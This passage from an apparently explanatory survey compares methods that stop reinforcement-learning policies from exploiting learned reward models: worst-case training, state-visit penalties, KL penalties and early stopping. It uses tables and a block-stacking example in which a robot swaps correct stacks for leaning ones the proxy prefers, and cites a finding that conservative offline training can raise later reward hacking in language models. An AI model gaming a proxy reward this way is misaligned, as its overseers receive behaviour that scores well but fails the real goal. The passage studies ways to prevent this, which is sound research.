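For $\kappa = 0.8$, $g = 2$ and $\chi^2 = 4$, this is 1.6, while the earlier bound guarantees only 1. The new objective therefore penalises the policy less for changes that the predicted reward explains.

The worst possible reward has no lower limit in states that the starting policy never visits, so the trained policy should avoid them entirely. In the traffic simulation, the older method's policy spent 0.04% of its time in such states, partly because its discriminator was undertrained, and the new method's policy spent none. Estimating the visiting frequencies accurately takes many samples. The proven error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

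The next table compares the two methods. Gains are relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Simulation | True gain, older method | True gain, worst-case method | Worst case, older method | Worst case, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic rules | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −28 | −1.7 |
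| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

In traffic, the new method reduced the true gain by a quarter because it guarded against rewards that were possible but not real. In the pandemic simulation, it turned a loss into a gain. In a language-model test, it reduced the gain by about a third.

A variant of the method gives up less by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as acceleration and the distance between cars. It achieved a true gain of 16.5 in traffic and 3.7 in the pandemic simulation, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from its list. A robot that works from camera images may not have a suitable list of features.

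Both methods need a value for $\kappa$. A robotics team could estimate it from human scores of the starting policy's behaviour. Random scoring errors would make the estimate too low and the training too cautious, but a mistake shared by the raters and the reward model would make the estimate too high.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop it early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the return rises at a constant rate in one direction across it. Training on the predicted reward moves the policy in that reward's direction until it hits a face, and then along the face.

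Suppose a robot divides its rollouts between stacking a block correctly, leaning it against a neighbouring block and doing nothing. The true rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, and the predicted rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. The table shows the steepest path.

| Stage | Correct | Leaning | Nothing | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| "Nothing" reaches zero | 37% | 63% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.49 |
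| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At first, the robot builds both correct and leaning stacks where it used to do nothing, which improves the true return. Once it always builds a stack, the predicted return can rise only if leaning stacks replace correct ones.

The change of direction is visible in the predicted reward alone. In the first stage, the predicted return rises by 0.75 per unit of distance, and in the second by only 0.14. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the team thinks possible between the directions of the predicted and true rewards. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop as soon as

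$$\frac{\text{rise in predicted return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{steepest possible rise}$$

Beyond this point, at least one reward within the angle $\theta$ would start to fall. In the example, the angle is 60°, so the threshold is $0.87 \times 0.75 = 0.65$, and training stops before leaning replaces any correct stacks. If the team knew the angle was below 10°, the threshold would be 0.13 and training could safely continue.

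The team tested the rule on small grids, trees and random worlds with up to 512 states. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In about four-fifths of experiments the true return would not have fallen, so stopping early could only lose reward.

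On a physical robot, the team would have to estimate the distances from rollouts, and these estimates would be noisy. The team would also need a value for $\theta$. If $\theta$ is too small, the rule may stop too late.

The same study also derives an objective for searching among all policies instead of stopping along one path. It penalises a policy by $\tan\theta$ times its perpendicular distance from the direction of the predicted reward. The worst-case method of 2026 has the same form, with $\kappa$ as the cosine of the angle, but it measures distance relative to how often the starting policy visits each state.

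### What each method gives up

Tests of these methods used different tasks and measures, so the figures in the next table allow only a rough comparison. For the two penalties, the table shows how much of the possible improvement the robot did not achieve. The possible improvement is the difference in performance between the starting policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

| Method | Exploitation prevented | Useful improvement lost |
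|---|---|---|
| Positive-unlabelled filter | False rewards in three simulated robot tasks | Little in lifting and stacking |
| Classifier trained on demonstrations | Not measured separately | 14% and 31% of the true-reward return in two tasks |
| Minimum of several models | Delayed in walking | Not measured |
| Pessimistic reward (language models) | Collapse without a KL penalty | None compared with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty |
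| KL penalty on actions | Collapse in four simulations | 30% in traffic, nearly all or all in the others except tomatoes (82%) |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | Collapse in four simulations | 16% in traffic, 14% in insulin dosing, 89% in the pandemic, none with tomatoes |
| Worst-case training | Also protects against other possible true rewards | About a quarter of the older method's gain in traffic and with tomatoes |
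| Early stopping | Every fall in small simulated worlds | 10% to 44% of reward on average |

The filter has the best record on robot tasks, but its labelled recordings ranged from random movement to expert skill, so they already covered most useful behaviour. With only a few hundred human scores, the filter might reject much more. In all four simulations, the penalty on visited states prevented the same collapses as the penalty on actions, but with a smaller drawback.

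Restraining the policy helps much less when the starting policy already shows the wrong behaviour. Training with a KL penalty still makes every highly scored kind of rollout more common, whether or not the score is right. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the arm pulled the wrong drawer more often after training, even in runs that raised its success rate. A filter that rejects unfamiliar rollouts would not remove the wrong-drawer ones if people had scored similar rollouts.

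Caution in one stage of training may also not carry over to the next. In language models, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative offline training can increase reward hacking when the model later learns online. A team that trains a robot arm offline under a strict penalty and then lets it learn from its own attempts would need to check again for reward hacking in the second stage.
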